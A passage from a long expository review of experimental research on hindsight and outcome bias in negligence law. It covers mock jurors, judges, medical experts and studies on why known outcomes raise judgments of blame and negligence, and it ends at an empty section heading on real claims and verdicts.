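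These figures are close, since a correlation of 0.17 with two groups of equal size corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. The 0.39 average excludes effects whose size was missing. Researchers are more likely to omit details of nonsignificant results, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

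The effect of a shift this size on verdicts depends on how close the case is. Suppose jurors' views of a defendant follow a bell curve, and jurors past a certain point on it find negligence. A shift of 0.39 standard deviations would then raise the share finding negligence from 5% to about 10%, from 24% to 38%, or from 50% to 65%. The rise from 24% to 57% in the drawbridge experiment corresponds to nearly 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the average. That could be because the case was unusually sensitive to outcome knowledge, or because the experiment was small and overestimated the effect by chance.

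Legal cases may also differ from the typical study. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the effect depends on how familiar people are with the task. They estimated that when the task is unfamiliar, knowing that an event occurred may lead 18% to 27% of observers to change a decision, for example from "not negligent" to "negligent". Labine and Labine regard their results as consistent with this estimate, and point out that most jurors know neither the professional standards for reasonable care nor the legal definition of negligence. However, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that almanac-style general-knowledge questions can produce unusually large effects, so averages that include them may overstate the bias in other settings.

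### What happens when jurors deliberate

All of the figures above come from people who judged alone. Real jurors have to explain their views to one another, which could weaken the bias. A juror who thinks the flood was obviously coming may have to answer another who remembers that the river had never reached the height of the bridge. Peters compares this to the experiments that reduced hindsight bias by making people consider other outcomes. But groups also tend to adopt the view most members started with, often in a more extreme form, so deliberation could strengthen a shared bias.

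Peters reports that the few experiments on group discussion found slightly less hindsight bias after groups of three to five people had talked. He thinks discussion among twelve jurors might reduce the bias more, since larger juries recall testimony more accurately and deliberate for longer, but nobody had tested this idea directly when he wrote.

Hindsight can affect verdicts more than it affects individual jurors, even if discussion slightly reduces each juror's bias. Suppose a jury of twelve always adopts the view that at least seven of its members hold at the start. If each juror has a 24% chance of favoring liability, as in the drawbridge hearing, about 1% of juries begin with a majority for liability. If the chance is 57%, as in the trial, 58% of juries do. The difference between the hearing and the trial is therefore 33 percentage points for individuals but 57 for juries. Even if discussion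 first lowered the 57% to 50%, 39% of juries would have a majority for liability.

Under the same rule, the bias would rarely change the verdict in a clearer case. If knowing the outcome raised each juror's chance of favoring liability from 5% to 20%, fewer than 1% of juries would have a majority for liability with or without that knowledge. Real juries do not follow the rule so strictly, and Peters cites research in which deliberation changed the result in as many as 30% of civil cases. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the bias should affect verdicts most in close cases, where jurors begin nearly evenly split.

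### How far the results apply to real trials

Peters argues that several features of a real trial besides deliberation could weaken the bias. Jurors know that their verdict will affect someone's life, and they will have to defend it to other people. Experiments on accountability suggest that people think harder about both sides when they must answer to someone whose views they don't know. The modest benefit of the juror role in the railroad experiment fits this argument, but the participants knew that nobody would have to pay.

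Peters also notes that most mock jurors get few facts and may rely on the outcome for lack of better information. In the studies he reviews, extra information that explained a bad outcome made it seem more predictable, while information about how things could have gone otherwise reduced the bias. A trial contains a good deal of both, since the plaintiff's lawyer will argue that the accident was bound to happen and the defense that it wasn't. The drawbridge tape included opposing lawyers and six witnesses, and the effect was still large.

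Juries are also only part of the system. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that most civil suits settle before trial and that judges decide many of the others. The value of a claim then depends largely on individual lawyers, clients and mediators, who know the outcome and don't deliberate as a jury would. Studies of professionals may not give the same results as studies of the public. For example, *Hindsight bias among psychiatrists* reports an effect on estimates of risk but none on findings of negligence.

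Together, the experiments are good evidence that knowing an outcome can cause people to judge the same conduct differently, because the researchers chose at random who would know it. They don't show how many real defendants lose for this reason. Researchers choose cases in which the verdict could go either way, since a one-sided case would show no effect, and few real juries are given an agreed cost, an agreed loss and a 10% cutoff. The 33-point gap comes from one invented drawbridge case, so the gap in an ordinary lawsuit could be much smaller or larger.

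## Experiments with judges and professional experts

Experiments suggest that judges can resist the influence of known outcomes in some rulings but not in others, and that expert reviewers often can't. Unlike most people in the mock-juror experiments, judges are trained to decide cases, and they decide some negligence cases without a jury. Doctors and other experts tell courts what a careful member of their profession would have done. If training protected judges and experts from the influence of known outcomes, courts could reduce the problem by leaving more of the decision to them.

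### Judges predicting an appeal

For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle warrants, preliminary hearings and many civil cases in American federal courts. The judges read about a prisoner who had sued a state official over negligent medical treatment. The trial court dismissed the suit. Because the prisoner had already lost a similar case, the court also penalized him under Rule 11, which lets courts punish groundless filings. It required him to get the chief judge's permission before filing any more claims, and he appealed.

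Each judge then read one of three randomly assigned endings, in which the appeals court affirmed the penalty, vacated (canceled) it, or sent the case back for a milder one. The researchers asked the judges which of the three outcomes had been most likely, given the facts of the case.

| Ending the judges read | Chose "affirmed" | Chose "vacated" | Chose "milder penalty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed (54 judges) | 81.5% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
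| Vacated (54 judges) | 27.8% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| Milder penalty (57 judges) | 40.4% | 21.1% | 38.6% |

Of the judges who read that the court affirmed the penalty, 82% thought this was the most likely result, compared with 34% of the other judges. Across all three groups, the shares choosing the ending they had read added up to 172%. If the endings had made no difference, the groups would have answered in about the same way, and the shares would have added up to about 100%.

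Every judge read about some outcome, so the figures can't be used to measure how much each outcome changed what judges would otherwise have thought. Judges who took the question literally could also have copied the answer from the passage, since the question was about what was most likely to have occurred. But most of those who read about the milder penalty chose a different outcome, so copying can't have been general.

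The judges were guessing how other judges had ruled on an appeal, which is quite different from deciding whether someone's conduct was legally negligent. The appeal's outcome was also better evidence than an accident usually is. Appeals judges are experts on what the law allows, so a judge who learns that they vacated a penalty has some reason to think it was legally weak from the start. A juror can infer much less from a flood about whether the city was careless. The experiment shows that judges can have hindsight bias about legal events, but it can't show how often they would wrongly find negligence.

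The researchers also gave the judges a problem about when an accident is fair evidence of carelessness. In a warehouse, workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a properly secured one 1% of the time. A barrel falls on a passer-by, and the judges had to estimate how likely it was that a worker had been careless.

Out of 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those fall. Of the other 99,900, 999 fall. So 90 of the 1,089 falling barrels, or 8.3%, fall because of carelessness. About 40% of the judges correctly chose the range from 0 to 25%, but about as many chose the range from 76 to 100%. The judges did better than doctors had on a nearly identical medical problem, which fewer than 20% solved. However, the judges had only four ranges to choose from, so one in four would have been right by guessing.

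Many of these judges had all the numbers they needed to weigh the accident correctly, yet they treated it as far stronger evidence than it was. This bears on Judge Posner's argument that much apparent hindsight bias is correct updating.

### Judges deciding negligence

Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case and randomly chose which of them would learn the outcome. Criminal negligence in German law requires a breach of a duty of care and harm that the defendant could have foreseen, so the researchers asked the judges how foreseeable the harm was and whether the defendant had been negligent.

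Judges who knew the outcome rated the harm as significantly more foreseeable and found negligence more often. The answers were consistent with knowledge of the outcome raising judges' ratings of foreseeability, which in turn made them more likely to find negligence.

These judges came from training courses. They were 31 years old on average and had one to eight years of trial experience, so the experiment can't rule out that a longer career would reduce the bias. The task was also slightly artificial for the judges who didn't know the outcome. A German negligence offense requires actual harm, and a judge who has read of none might hesitate to find negligence for that reason alone. But this wouldn't explain why the judges who knew the outcome rated the harm as more foreseeable.

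Oeberst and Goeckenjan found no significant difference between the two groups on one measure, which asked whether *some* harm had been foreseeable without saying what harm. They suspect that the groups understood the question differently, because judges who knew the outcome would think of the actual harm and the others would have to guess. That is plausible, but hindsight may also have a weaker effect on how dangerous an act seems in general than on how foreseeable a particular result seems. If so, a court's phrasing of the question would matter a good deal.

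### Police searches

Judges did much better when they ruled on police searches. Police in the United States usually need probable cause to search a car, which means a reasonable belief that they will find contraband or evidence of a crime. A judge may decide whether there is probable cause before the search, when an officer asks for a warrant, or afterward, when a defendant asks the court to exclude what the police found without one. The standard is the same both times, but in the second case the judge knows what was in the car.

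Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information*, built an experiment around the following scenario. An officer outside a rock concert sees a nervous, well-dressed man fiddle with something in the trunk of a BMW and go inside. Later the officer walks over to the car to close an open window and smells what he believes, from a training session several years earlier, to be burnt methamphetamine. He can see some eye drops, a local map and a couple of empty beer cans, but no drugs.

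In one experiment, some judges decided whether to grant an officer a telephone warrant to search a car's trunk. Others learned that the officer had searched the trunk without a warrant and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder earlier that day. Probable cause was found by 23.9% of the judges deciding on the warrant and 27.7% of those who knew what the search had found, a difference that was not significant. Nearly three quarters of the judges who knew were willing to exclude the evidence, even though this might help a murderer go free.

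In three later experiments reported in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) asked 900 state and federal judges to rule on hypothetical searches. Again, the rulings were similar in foresight and hindsight. With so many judges, the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large effect, but two opposite effects could have canceled out. A judge might be more lenient about a search because it turned up drugs, but also stricter out of disapproval that the officer didn't call in for a warrant.

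Knowing the result still distorted the judges' estimates of what the search was likely to find, but not their rulings. The study of psychiatrists found a similar pattern. The judges' result is odd because probable cause is itself a judgment about what a search will probably find.

People without legal training seem to do worse on this question, as the undergraduates did in the 1991 experiment on consent searches. In *Search and Reflect*, Marshall, Brank and Groscup (2024) reported that knowing the result of a warrantless car search made participants more likely to find probable cause, whether the result was expected or surprising. The cases differed from the ones the judges read, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that judges have learned something that helps them with this question.

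### What might protect judges' rulings on searches

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich have suggested that the detail of search law protects judges from hindsight bias. Courts have ruled on an enormous number of searches, so a judge can check whether the smell of a drug was enough to justify a search in earlier cases without estimating the probability that a particular car's trunk contained drugs. This would explain how judges' estimates could change while their rulings didn't. Negligence law gives judges less guidance, since the question is often whether the defendant took "reasonable care".

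However, detailed rules don't always keep information out of a decision. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes an experiment on attorney-client privilege, which also has well-developed rules. A consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. In one version of the case, judges first had to rule on whether the studio could use a recording in which the consultant admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Most of them ruled that the recording was privileged, so they should have ignored it when deciding the rest of the case. Only 29% of these judges (7 of 24) then found for the consultant, compared with 56% (25 of 45) of judges who knew nothing about a recording.

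The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out the judges who would have allowed the recording, and they may already have differed from the others. Still, it suggests that detailed rules protect against bias only in the decision they apply to. The judges could rule correctly on the privilege and still let the recording affect their view of what the two men had agreed at breakfast. Whether a defendant took reasonable care is a similarly open question, so a judge who knows that the outcome shouldn't count could still be influenced by it.

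The three researchers also point out that judges had to make a prediction in the appeal problem but a ruling in the car search problem. Being asked for a ruling might remind judges to think about the law. But Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked judges for findings of negligence, not predictions, and those judges were still affected.

Practice could also explain the difference. American judges rule on searches both before and after they happen, so they regularly apply the same standard without knowing the result. They don't get this practice with negligence, because courts aren't asked to approve a drain or a drawbridge before a flood. Practice would fit the contrast between the American and German judges, but it evidently doesn't correct judges' estimates of how likely the drugs were, since knowing the result still changed them.

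None of these experiments can show which explanation is right, because negligence and search cases differ in how much detailed law governs them, how often judges assess them before the outcome is known, and many other ways. A better test would vary one of these differences at a time, for example by giving judges the same accident under a detailed safety code and under a general duty of reasonable care.

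The researchers also disagree about whether careful thought helps. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich think intricate law helps partly because it makes judges wary of their intuition. Oeberst and Goeckenjan answer that hindsight bias comes from careful thought. People who learn of an event look for its causes, give more weight to the facts that fit and neglect the rest. They don't show the bias when they are too mentally occupied to do this. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think that to counter the bias, judges would have to consider specifically how the same facts could have led to a different result.

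The two views are easier to reconcile if the effect of careful thought depends on what the judge is thinking about. A judge who compares the smell of methamphetamine with the facts of earlier cases is thinking hard but doesn't need to explain why the drugs were in the trunk. But a judge deciding whether a death was foreseeable will almost inevitably think about how it happened. If so, telling judges to take their time would be poor advice for negligence cases.

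### Judges compared with jurors

Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi compared hindsight bias in judges and jurors in 1998. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, cite that 1998 paper among several in which people who knew of the harm found it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent. They describe the wider evidence as showing that judges are less prone to hindsight bias than lay jurors, but not immune to it.

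In 1999, Viscusi reported little evidence of hindsight bias among judges at a law-and-economics conference. Judges who choose to attend such a conference may be unusually comfortable with weighing costs against probabilities, so other judges might show more of the bias.

Another direct comparison, involving a different kind of later information, is less favorable to judges. Guthrie describes a 1994 study in which Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave Ohio judges and jurors a case about a man who was burned while pouring gasoline on a pile of leaves. He blamed the maker of the gasoline can. Some participants also learned that the company had later sent its customers a warning and recall letter, and that a judge had excluded the letter from the trial. American courts generally don't allow such evidence as proof of negligence or of a defect, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix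 things after an accident.

Of the judges who had heard of the letter, 25% held the company liable, compared with none of those who hadn't. Among jurors, the share rose from about 9% to 27%. The experiment didn't test the effect of knowing the outcome, since all the participants knew about the burns. It is still relevant because a court that judges conduct in hindsight also has to set aside something it knows, and these judges were no better at that than the jurors.

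### Doctors who review other doctors' work

Courts often depend on expert witnesses in professional negligence cases. A medical expert knows the work much better than a judge does, but usually also knows how the patient fared.

In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anesthesiologists to review cases in which a patient had been injured, some temporarily and some permanently. For each of 21 cases, the researchers wrote a second version that described the same care but gave the injury the opposite severity. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

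These are large changes for specialists judging their own field. In the railroad experiment, by contrast, the amount of damage made no difference. A reviewer could argue that a permanent injury is some evidence of a mistake missing from the written record, but that evidence would have to be strong to justify a change this large. Every patient in the study was injured, so the figures reflect the severity of the harm, not whether there was any.

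Radiologists reviewing a case can look at the original image again, and knowing the outcome can change what they see in it. This problem doesn't arise when a written case states the facts. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) lists a 1993 study of women whose breast cancer showed up on a mammogram. Radiologists checked the women's earlier mammograms for signs of cancer. They identified signs in 41% of cases when they read the images blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings.

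The informed readers may have been right, since someone who knows where a tumor was eventually found may notice a faint mark that really is an early tumor. But a court has to decide whether a radiologist who didn't know where to look was careless to miss it, and an expert witness can truthfully say that the mark is visible without answering that question.

Hindsight bias also affects estimates of how often radiologists make mistakes. Brady cites an error rate of 3% to 5% in day-to-day work and about 30% in retrospective studies. Hindsight can explain only part of this gap, because retrospective studies often start with patients who turned out to be ill and therefore include many more difficult images.

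Radiologists often disagree even when they read scans blind. In a 2010 study, three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without knowing what the original reports said. They had major disagreements with other people's reports 26% of the time and with their own earlier reports 32% of the time. A Wisconsin appeals court held that a radiologist can use proper care and still miss something an average radiologist would have found, because people sometimes miss things even when they look carefully.

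*A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) examined how doctors' thinking changes when they learn an outcome. The researchers held focus groups with doctors in the north-west of England and North Wales about a psychiatric case adapted from a real homicide investigation. Halfway through the discussion, each group heard that the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had not been involved in any incident.

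The doctors kept the treatment plans they had favored before, but saw the case differently. Those who heard of a homicide put more emphasis than before on parts of a letter about the danger to other people. Those who heard that nothing had happened thought much better of the original plan. The doctors also constructed stories to explain the ending they had heard, and became less sure of their own plans if it surprised them.

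These preliminary results come from a sample of only ten, so they are useful mainly for describing how the bias might work. The doctors had already committed to a plan in front of colleagues, which would make it awkward to change. An expert witness who knows the outcome from the start has made no such commitment, so that knowledge could have a stronger influence on the expert's view of the right treatment.

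### Whether more training would help

Bigus and Georgiou conclude from a mathematical model that training judges to resist hindsight bias could make auditors waste more money. They assume that judges are biased and work out how an auditor would respond, but they did not test any judges.

In the model, a judge who learns of an accounting failure gives the auditor credit for less work than the auditor actually did. Suppose that a company is in trouble and investors will lose $100,000 if its auditor fails to notice. If the auditor spends x thousand dollars on the audit, the chance of missing the problem is 1/(1 + x). The total cost, in thousands of dollars, is

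x + 100/(1 + x)

which is lowest at x = 9. The audit then costs $9,000 and the expected loss is $10,000, for a total of $19,000. The law therefore requires $9,000 of work, and an auditor who does that much should owe nothing.

Now suppose the judge overlooks $6,000 of the work, so the auditor has to spend $15,000 to get credit for $9,000. That is cheaper than spending $9,000, losing in court and paying an expected $10,000 in damages, so the auditor does too much work. If the judge overlooks $12,000, the auditor would have to spend $21,000 to be safe, so the auditor does the right amount of work and accepts the damages, for an expected total of $19,000. Training that reduced the bias from $12,000 to $6,000 would therefore raise spending on the audit from $9,000 to $15,000. The extra work would prevent some losses, but about $2,250 of the added spending would be wasted.

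Training would not have this effect if it removed the bias completely or if the bias was mild to begin with. The result also requires auditors to know roughly how biased judges are, which they could hardly learn from the few experiments on judges so far. Because the model includes only the total cost, a strongly biased court counts as efficient under it, even though an auditor who met every legal requirement would lose every case there.

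## Experiments on why outcomes change judgments of negligence

Knowing about an accident could make people find negligence more often for several reasons, and a remedy that works against one of them may not work against another. The drawbridge experiment couldn't distinguish hindsight bias about the risk from outcome bias about the decision. Later experiments have tried to separate the possible explanations.

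Apart from hindsight and outcome bias, people might infer from the harm that the person was probably careless. They might also consider the result part of what "reasonable" means. Jurors would then be using the word correctly in its everyday sense, but not in its legal sense.

### Judging a decision when the risk is known

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 medical cases, including the heart operation with the 8% death rate. The patient was a 55-year-old man who had been forced to stop working, and the operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. The students rated the decision to operate more highly when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that it had failed. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations when a physician had made the decision and 0.21 when the patient had. With so few students, the smaller difference could easily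 be due to chance.

In this experiment, the same people judged both outcomes, and some students said they had given matching ratings because they remembered their earlier answer. The replication in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* therefore had each of 692 people read about only one outcome, as a juror would. Participants also had to answer a question about the 8% death rate correctly before rating the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. The patient's decision averaged 1.76 and 0.90.

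Since everyone had just confirmed the 8% figure, few people can have misremembered the general risk. But some may have suspected that this man's own risk was higher and that his physician should have noticed, so the result doesn't quite prove that the outcome affected the ratings directly. The replication also had no group that wasn't told the outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

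The researchers then asked whether people should take the outcome into account. Only 44 participants said people definitely or probably shouldn't, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The estimate is rough because the group was small, but it suggests that outcomes can influence people who think they shouldn't count.

Most of the other participants said that the outcome should count. The average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale in every group, which counts against the view that the effect is just an unintended error. However, the question came after the rating, so some people may have been defending the rating they had just given. Others may have taken "the outcome" to include the possible death that a physician ought to consider in advance. The researchers classed only 16.5% of participants' own explanations for their ratings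 as being about the outcome.

### From the flood to the farmer's blame

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń tried to trace the steps by which an outcome influences blame. They ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total and preregistered them by publicly recording their plans before collecting the data.

Five of the experiments used a story about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer whose seasonal workers live near a river that flooded two years ago. She paid for flood protection in previous years, but this year she thinks there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

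Participants estimated how objectively likely the flood had been and rated their agreement that Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood. They then rated whether she had been aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she *should* have been aware of one (negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved.

In the first experiment, 169 people each read one ending. Those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely, found Ms. Russel more negligent and blamed her more, with differences of 0.61 to 0.78 standard deviations. The difference for punishment was larger, at 1.18 standard deviations.

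Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For blame, the data fitted a path in which the flood made people think Ms. Russel had weaker reasons for her belief, which made her seem more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. After they allowed for those steps, the outcome had no significant direct effect on blame. For punishment, about two thirds of the effect was direct. The results were much the same for a second story, in which a man testing a repaired car speeds through an intersection on a usually deserted highway and either meets nobody or injures another driver.

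Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that hindsight bias about probability is the source of the extra blame, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Participants' plain estimates of the flood's likelihood did not significantly mediate the effect of the outcome on blame. Their answers to the question about "good reasons" did, and Kneer and Skoczeń treat those answers as a measure of probability from the farmer's point of view, though they admit that the two aren't quite the same. Someone who says that the farmer lacked good reasons has already come close to calling her unreasonable, so it isn't surprising that the answer predicts judgments of negligence.

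Mediation analysis also can't establish which judgment came first, because the researchers randomly assigned the ending but only measured the judgments that followed. According to the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, people blame first and then adjust their views of risk and care to justify the blame. All participants also answered the probability questions first, so some may have chosen their later answers to be consistent with those.

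### Judging both outcomes side by side

Kneer and Skoczeń used a separate test of whether people who count the outcome are making a mistake by their own standards. If people think that a flood makes a farmer more negligent, they should still say so when they compare an unlucky farmer with a lucky one. If they don't, the difference between the groups was probably an error.

In the second experiment, 84 people read about two farmers who did the same thing, one of whom had a flood. About four in five rated the two farmers equally negligent, and about as many gave probabilities within five percentage points of each other. The remaining differences in negligence ratings were small but statistically significant. In the speeding story, 90% gave the same rating for negligence and 86% for blame. But about half the participants in each experiment thought the person who had caused harm deserved a different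 amount of punishment from the one who had not. On this evidence, most people don't share the intuition behind the philosophical puzzle of moral luck, except perhaps about punishment.

People who compare cases side by side can easily see what the researchers are varying, and they may give equal ratings to look consistent. Baron and Hershey's students could match their answers in a similar way.

People who learn sensibly from outcomes would also give equal ratings. Someone who reads only about a flood has some reason to think the river is more dangerous than it seemed. But people who read about both farms have the same evidence about each, one flood and one dry season, and should judge a flood equally likely at each. The comparison therefore can't show that people who read only one ending were wrong to raise their estimates, though it suggests that most people don't think a flood in itself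 makes a farmer more negligent.

### Changing what people know about the risk

The other flood experiments tested three ways of reducing the effect. In one, 175 people estimated the probability before they learned the ending and again afterward. Another, with 321 people, compared the ordinary version with one in which participants read both possible endings before learning which had happened. In the last, 169 people read that Ms. Russel's case had gone to court and that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

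The table gives the difference between the flood and no-flood endings in standard deviations.

| What participants read | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Both farmers side by side | Small | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| One ending, after estimating the risk | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both possible endings, then the real one | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
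| One ending, with the expert's 5% | 0.28, not significant | 0.38 | 0.63 |

With the flood and speeding stories combined, estimating the risk in advance did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on judgments of negligence or blame. It would also be hard to arrange in court, because jurors usually learn about the harm almost at once.

Reading both possible endings worked better. In the farmer experiment's comparison group, the effects on blame and punishment were 0.94 and 1.22, so the extra ending roughly halved the first and cut the second by nearly two thirds. The drawbridge jurors were also encouraged to imagine that no flood had happened, but this made almost no difference. The farmer experiment may have succeeded because participants read a specific alternative rather than having to invent one, but the stories and procedures differed in many other ways.

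With the expert's estimate, outcome no longer had a significant effect on perceived probability or negligence. Kneer and Skoczeń describe the bias as canceled out, which is too strong for this experiment alone. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on negligence, calculated from the sample size, runs from about zero to 0.58, so the true effect could be almost as large as the original 0.61. When they combined both stories, however, the expert's estimate did significantly reduce outcome's effect on negligence.

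This is better evidence than the mediation analysis that beliefs about risk affect findings of negligence, because here the researchers changed what people knew about the risk. But more than half of the participants still gave an objective probability above the 5% the expert had just stated. Correcting the estimate of risk also did not remove the outcome's effect on blame and punishment.

### Whether "reasonable" has a different everyday meaning

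In *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus*, Kneer (2022) argues instead that ordinary people's concept of reasonableness depends on results, while the law's does not. If so, jurors who call a careful but unlucky decision unreasonable would be applying their own concept correctly, and lawmakers would have made the error by assuming that jurors shared the legal one.

His first experiment is loosely based on a famous negligence case about tugboats that lacked reliable radios. In the story, Mr. Garcia buys five cargo ships and chooses the second-cheapest plan for checking their security systems, with a check every six months. Participants read either that nothing had gone wrong fifteen months later, or that a system had failed and a ship had hit a rock and spilled 40 tons of crude oil. Those who read that nothing had gone wrong rated his choice 5.24 on a seven-point scale of reasonableness, compared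 with 3.96 for those who read about the spill.

In the second experiment, people rated the choice before and after they learned what happened. The average rating fell from 5.43 to 4.09 among those who read about the spill and rose slightly, from 5.12 to 5.40, among those who read the good ending. Rating the choice beforehand did not reduce the difference between the two groups. Kneer reasons that people would have kept their original rating if they thought outcomes were irrelevant, and he concludes from the changes that results are part of the concept.

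But someone with hindsight bias would change the rating too, because after reading about the spill they would believe that the risk had been higher all along and that their first answer had been too generous. The people who estimated the flood risk in advance also changed their answers after learning the outcome, and Kneer and Skoczeń classed that change as a bias. Kneer's participants judged one person at two different times, a design he calls "within-subjects". They didn't compare a lucky Garcia with an unlucky one. That comparison led Kneer and Skoczeń to say that most people's ideas of probability and negligence do *not* depend on outcomes. Kneer's experiments can't show whether people making the same comparison would judge the two Garcias equally reasonable.

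His third experiment deals with part of this problem by stating the risk. A doctor considers giving a patient with inflamed intestines a drug that has a 3% chance of damaging her liver. Kneer kept only the 125 people who still gave the risk as 3% after learning the result. When the drug harmed the patient, their average rating of the decision fell from 5.48 to 4.51. When it cured her, the rating rose from 5.45 to 5.98. The results were similar when he included those who gave other figures.

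This is good evidence that misjudging the chance of liver damage isn't the whole explanation. However, the drug also fails to cure the inflammation in the bad ending. Participants knew beforehand that it was "very effective" but had no figure for how often it worked, so the failure could have made them think the drug had been a worse choice from the start. A fairer test would state the chances of both a cure and liver damage, and change only whether the liver damage occurred.

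Participants in the two sets of experiments also judged different statements. Whether "she should have been aware of a substantial risk" depends largely on probability, so an expert who states the probability has nearly settled it. Whether "it was reasonable to prescribe the drug" also depends on the benefits and the alternatives, and "reasonable" may simply mean that the choice was a good one. This could explain why stating the risk greatly weakened the outcome's effect on judgments of negligence but left a large effect (0.94 standard deviations) on judgments of reasonableness. Judges often ask jurors about reasonable care, so Kneer's wording may be closer to what jurors hear.

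The heart-surgery replication gives Kneer's view some support, since most participants said the outcome should count. In a direct test, though, participants would compare two identical decisions with different results and say whether one was more *reasonable* than the other.

### Inferring carelessness from harm

In many of these experiments, participants know little about how careful the person was. In *They Should Have Known Better*, Nobes and Martin tested whether people then assume the person was careless. They used an earlier story about a driver, Cynthia, who steers through a pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. The pile contains either large sticks or two hidden children, who die. The 343 participants read that she had been careful, negligent or reckless, or read nothing about her care.

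Blame depended mainly on how careful Cynthia was, which accounted for about 31% of the variation in blame, allowing for the outcome. The outcome accounted for about 2%. People who knew nothing about her care blamed her about as much as those who read that she had been negligent. The outcome had a small effect on blame, mostly by changing how negligent people thought she was.

The results for punishment were different. When Cynthia was negligent or reckless and the children died, 80% of participants would have sent her to jail for at least a few weeks. Only 5% would have done so when she was equally careless but hit sticks, and 34% when she was careful but the children died. People seem to want both fault and harm before they punish severely, much as a negligence claim requires both breach and damage.

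Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, repeated an older experiment about a homeowner, Peter Garmess, who hears noises upstairs and kills an apparent intruder with either a baseball bat or a gun. Depending on the version, the man he kills is a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend, whom he had never met. The 300 participants rated Garmess as clearly more negligent when he had killed the boyfriend, although he had taken the same precautions in both cases.

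The victim's identity hardly seems like good evidence of carelessness here. A participant might think that Garmess should have known who had keys to his house, but the story gives little reason to think so. Participants seem more likely to have adjusted their view of his care to fit the result than to have sensibly filled in missing facts. Nobes and colleagues also discuss whether people might assign blame before they judge negligence.

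Results from experiments with this story have conflicted on when the outcome matters. In 1992, Enzle and Hawkins found that the victim's identity affected blame only when Garmess used a gun. In 2004, Mazzocco and colleagues found that it affected blame with either weapon. Nobes and colleagues found an effect with the bat but not with the gun. Their second experiment used stronger contrasts, with Garmess either armed or unarmed and the suspected intruder either harmed or unharmed. Perceived negligence again had a substantial effect on blame, while the outcome had a strong direct effect on punishment. The evidence that outcomes affect punishment more directly than blame is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way that weapon and victim combine.

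### What would help under each explanation

If jurors mainly misjudge the risk, they need a trustworthy estimate of what it was before the accident, or a detailed account of how events could have turned out differently. Kneer and Skoczeń favor both, but warn that expert estimates are so influential that they need careful handling. Their participants heard from only one expert, and nobody contradicted the estimate. In American and British trials the parties usually choose the experts, so jurors might hear one side's expert put the risk at 5% and the other's put it at 20%. An expert who makes the estimate after the accident may also have hindsight bias.

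If jurors infer carelessness from the harm, direct evidence of what the defendant did should help the defendant more than a probability. Participants who read that Cynthia had driven carefully blamed her less than those who read nothing about her care. But if jurors blame first and then reinterpret the facts to fit, even good evidence of care may not protect the defendant. Having jurors judge the conduct before they learn the result would be safer.

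The effect of outcomes on punishment should be considered separately, because people may think it right to punish more when the harm is worse. A finding of liability is partly a judgment about care and partly a decision to make someone pay, so a juror's feeling that a terrible accident calls for a penalty may influence the finding of breach. Asking jurors about care and payment separately might limit this, although none of these experiments tested this with real verdicts.

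If Kneer is right about the word "reasonable", warning jurors about bias wouldn't address the problem, because they would see nothing wrong with counting the outcome. They would need an explanation of what the law means by the word. His participants received no legal definition, so his experiments can't show whether one would help. The judge in the drawbridge experiment told students to use only the information the city had at the time, and most of them still held the city liable. The 44 people in the surgery replication who thought outcomes shouldn't count were also influenced by them, so jurors may need more than the right definition.

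## Evidence from real claims and verdicts

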